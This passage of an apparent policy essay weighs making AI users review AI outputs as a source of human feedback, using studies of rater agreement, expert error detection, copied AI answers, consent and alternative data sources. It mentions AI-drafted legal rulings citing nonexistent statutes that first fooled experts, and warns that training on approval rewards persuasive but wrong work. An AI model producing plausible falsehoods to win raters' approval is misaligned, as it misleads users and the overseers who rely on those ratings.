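Conferences can require authors to review papers because authors badly want to publish there. A researcher may spend months on a paper, so three reviews add little to the work. Someone who makes a study guide with a chatbot in five minutes would spend more than three times as long on three reviews, and could avoid them by posting the guide somewhere else.

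A site that required its users to review AI outputs would give them a reason to look for alternatives. Stack Overflow has lost almost all of its new-question volume since 2014, which shows that people can abandon a site almost completely once they have an easier way to get what it offers, although a review obligation was not why they left.

People who leave take their submissions with them, so they would not create a backlog. But their departure would reduce the amount of oversight data, and probably its quality. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI for a living, mentions an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. At that rate, 18 minutes is worth $13.50. A professional who could earn that has more reason to leave than a teenager with free time, so the site would tend to lose the people whose judgments it most needed.

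The obligation would also limit heavy users. X allows its most successful AI writers to submit 500 notes a day, but someone who reviewed for eight hours a day could publish only 26 pieces of work on the imaginary site. The operator of an automated account would have to hire reviewers, publish far less or have an AI do the reviews.

A site that requires reviews is most likely to keep its users if it offers something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as a large audience, free computing time or credit towards a course. It could also let people pay a fee instead of reviewing, which would keep busy professionals on the site but lose their judgments. The site could estimate how many people would leave by applying the requirement to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half were still publishing a month later.

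### Everyday preferences

Most people can say which of two replies to bad news they would rather receive, but they often disagree. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three people compared each pair of answers and chose among four verdicts. All three gave the same verdict 39 percent of the time, compared with the 6 percent expected from guessing, and all three differed 8 percent of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies.

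Many of these disagreements are mild. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the others. The remaining five seldom picked opposite winners. In 63 percent of the disagreements between two of them, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

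The majority calculation doesn't apply to questions of taste, because they have no right answer. A developer wants to know how many people prefer each reply, and five ratings measure that poorly. If the public is evenly split, five raters will split four to one or five to zero 37.5 percent of the time. Training a reward model on thousands of comparisons can make up for this, as long as the raters have similar tastes to the chatbot's users. The imaginary site's raters all publish AI-assisted work, and they may like AI's writing style more than other people do.

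Longer and more factual work does not necessarily divide people more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and they agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. If each pair had one better report and the experts made independent mistakes, the share of correct judgments, p, would satisfy

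p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714

This gives p = 0.83. By the same formula, two raters who are each right 70 percent of the time would agree on only 58 percent of pairs, so the illustration assumes considerably weaker raters than these. But agreement can overstate accuracy, because two raters may both wrongly prefer the longer report.

### Work that is hard to check

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated chatbot answers were more satisfied with deep answers that had many references, even if their credibility was doubtful. The evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so missed factual errors.

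Expertise helps reviewers find errors, but not always at first glance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on language models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The rulings they drafted looked so professional that the expert jury initially thought they were legally valid. On closer reading, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some had cited statutes that don't exist. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. A user with three minutes and no legal training would be unlikely to notice them.

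Even experts who read carefully may disagree about work in their own field. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

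Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards they matched 49 percent of the time, so the discussions did not produce general agreement. Agreement was 68 percent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, but those were only 65 of the 353. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time on the resulting test set of 92 pairs.

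The researchers spent an average of about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. The imaginary site gives its users less than a third of that time and no one to talk to. It would also have to collect five times as many ratings if it discarded four fifths of them.

### How many warnings should count

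A majority vote is a poor way to find errors that most raters miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44 percent of the wrong ratings and to 10 percent of the correct ones. If five such experts checked each item independently, the result would depend on how many of them had to object:

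| What counts as a warning | Errors caught | Good items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One expert working alone objects | 44% | 10% |
| At least one of five objects | 94% | 41% |
| At least two of five object | 73% | 8% |
| At least three of five object | 39% | 1% |

A majority of five experts would catch fewer errors than one expert working alone. Requiring only two objections would do better than the lone expert in both columns. The actual gain would be smaller, because experts tend to miss the same subtle errors, and people who review only because they must would probably miss more of them.

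### Whether the judgments are people's own

A compulsory review is an obvious task for users to delegate to AI, since they probably still have the model open after making something with it. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, found that handing over whole tasks was already common.

Estimates of how often people pass off AI answers as their own vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 paid participants in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use in under 10 percent of responses from Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, but in over 80 percent from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98 percent for earlier work, so requiring high ratings did not prevent suspected AI use.

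Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports more reassuring results from a larger study. Fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses collected by 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16 percent of 400 responses on Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers can't examine.

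Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have had help with even one written answer, while the Prolific study mainly tested for software that completed surveys by itself. Both found far more cases on Mechanical Turk, which suggests that the source of the raters matters a great deal. A site that requires AI users to review can't choose its raters as carefully as a recruitment company can.

Pay and the threat of dismissal don't prevent copying either. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts.

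Such audits are harder when each review is a single click. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign of AI use, but a reviewer can read a model's verdict and click the matching button without doing either. The site could ask for a written reason with each rating, which would leave more evidence but take more time. Blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers Xu and Malkin got from Mechanical Turk. They also note that models can pass typical attention checks, arguably better than people can, so the hidden test in each set of six would mostly catch people who guessed.

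Copying may reduce the accuracy of ratings less than guessing does. If each rater has a 30 percent chance of copying the answer of a model that is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of five raters is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they guess instead of copying. But a copied model repeats its mistakes, so they don't cancel out in training as random mistakes partly do.

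### Consent and licensing

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced an agreement to supply OpenAI with its users' questions and answers. Some users protested by deleting or defacing their posts, and the site restored the posts and suspended some of the protesters. Contributors had already published their answers under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to reuse them with credit, but many evidently did not feel they had agreed to help train a commercial chatbot. They had written those answers voluntarily, and people required to review AI outputs might object even more strongly.

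X, by contrast, bans training foundation models with its content, as Miller and colleagues mention. The ban keeps volunteers' work from competitors but doesn't stop X from training its own version of Grok on Community Notes data. It also limits the research that Li and colleagues hoped for when they called the open data a "unique testbed" for new training methods.

An obligation weakens consent, because people who refuse can't publish. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent may not count as freely given if a company makes it a condition of a service that doesn't need the data. The scheme might still be lawful, because companies can sometimes rely on other legal grounds. It would be safer to require everyone to review in order to publish, but let each person choose whether a developer may train on their ratings. If two in five agreed, the developer would get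 20,000 ratings a day instead of 50,000, or an average of two for each output.

Requiring reviews could also compromise the privacy of the people whose work is reviewed. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) found that people employed to improve OpenAI's models were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. A user who submits a study guide expects strangers to read the guide, but not the conversation that produced it. Reviewers may need to see the original request to judge whether the AI did what the user asked, so the site would have to get the user's permission to show it or have reviewers judge the output without it.

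At $45 an hour, the hypothetical site's users would contribute work worth $135,000 a day. Most of them could not earn that rate, but even a tenth of that amount would be a substantial amount of free work for a company. The site could return some of the value to users as credits for using AI, or publish the ratings for anyone to use.

### Other ways to get human judgments

| Source | Main cost to the developer | Who takes part | Main threat to reliability |
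|---|---|---|---|
| Review obligation | Checking reviews, and users who leave | People with AI-assisted work to publish | Little effort, copied answers |
| Paid experts | Wages | Professionals who need or want extra work | Copied answers, honest disagreement |
| Open volunteer projects | Running the project | Enthusiasts | A narrow group whose interest fades |
| Public comparison sites | Free use of the models | People curious about AI | Preference for style over accuracy |
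| AI feedback | Computing | Nobody | Errors that models share |

Paid experts are the most direct competitor to required user review. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. On one project, several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the result. Such criteria are expensive to write, but a developer can apply them to any number of answers, whereas a rating applies to only one.

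Pay also affects who takes part. Paid reviewers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). A surgeon with a full schedule is probably as hard to recruit for paid reviewing as for compulsory reviewing. But a company that pays reviewers can at least test applicants and reject most of them.

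Researchers have also been moving away from using large anonymous crowds to label data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that the share of labeling tasks in language technology papers that used crowdsourcing fell from 47 percent in 2018–2021 to 25 percent in 2022–2025. Requiring AI users to review outputs would bring back a crowd, and its members would have less incentive than paid crowdworkers to do the work well.

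Volunteers have produced useful training data without any obligation. In 2023 the OpenAssistant project published a set of conversations with about 161,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers, or about 34 ratings each. The imaginary site would collect 461,000 ratings in just over nine days, and would keep collecting them after the novelty wore off, which OpenAssistant did not. But OpenAssistant's contributors knew from the start that they were making open training data, so the project avoided most of the argument about consent.

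On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They get free access to the models and choose requests they care about, so they have some reason to read the answers. But nobody checks whether a voter knows the subject, and a developer can rank higher by making its model sound more likeable. These sites already supply many everyday preferences, the kind of judgment a review obligation could most easily provide.

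AI feedback is the cheapest option and can look more reliable than it is. *EuroExec* (2026) compared how people and an AI model scored answers to business decisions that European executives might face. The AI's scores correlated better with people's scores than those people's scores did with one another. However, the AI strengthened the correlation by exaggerating the differences between models, overrating the best and underrating the worst. Its scores still missed the range and subtlety of human opinion.

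AI judges are also most dependable where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, an AI judge scored 0.93 out of 1 on simple yes-or-no ratings when all five people agreed, and did worse the more they disagreed. On the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, the best model chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

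Some problems need neither kind of judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce deception and other faults in language models, and measured success with existing benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. As developers automate whatever a benchmark can measure, they will need people mostly for work that is hard to check, which is also where compulsory reviewers are likely to be weakest.

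### The most and least promising uses

A review obligation seems most useful for finding visible faults in work submitted to the site, such as a program that doesn't run or a study guide that skips half the syllabus. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are faulty and the reviewers do as well as *EduPanel*'s experts. If the site sends every submission with at least two objections to a paid expert, the expert will see 146 submissions, 73 of them faulty, instead of all 1,000. Users would get a better site in return for their time, and the site would not have to let anyone train on their ratings.

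The best argument against this use is that an AI filter could probably find the same faults without annoying anybody. X already screens drafts of AI-written notes this way before people see them. A site with a good filter might need human reviews only for a random sample of submissions, to find out what the filter misses. One or two reviews from each user would be enough for that.

Collecting everyday preferences is the next best use of required reviews, if the site asks permission to train on them. The raters would be more varied than a small team of contractors, and one careless rating among thousands does limited harm. But volunteers on comparison sites already provide such ratings, so a developer would have to show that compulsory raters add something. Speakers of languages underrepresented in other sources might do so.

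A review obligation is much less suited to monitoring AI systems for rare and serious failures. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, the two-objection rule would catch 73 of the 100 faulty outputs in a batch of 100,000, but it would also flag about 8,100 good ones. Experts would have to read more than 110 false alarms for each real failure, even if ordinary users were as good as experts at noticing failures.

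Required reviews are least promising as a way to reward a model for expert work that the reviewers can't check. Legal rulings that initially persuaded an expert jury would persuade most users too, and training on those users' approval would teach the model to write more such rulings. The best counterargument is that some users are lawyers, doctors and engineers, and the site could send them work in their own fields, as conferences try to do with papers. But those users could also earn the most by spending the time elsewhere, so a developer that needs their judgment would probably do better to pay for it.
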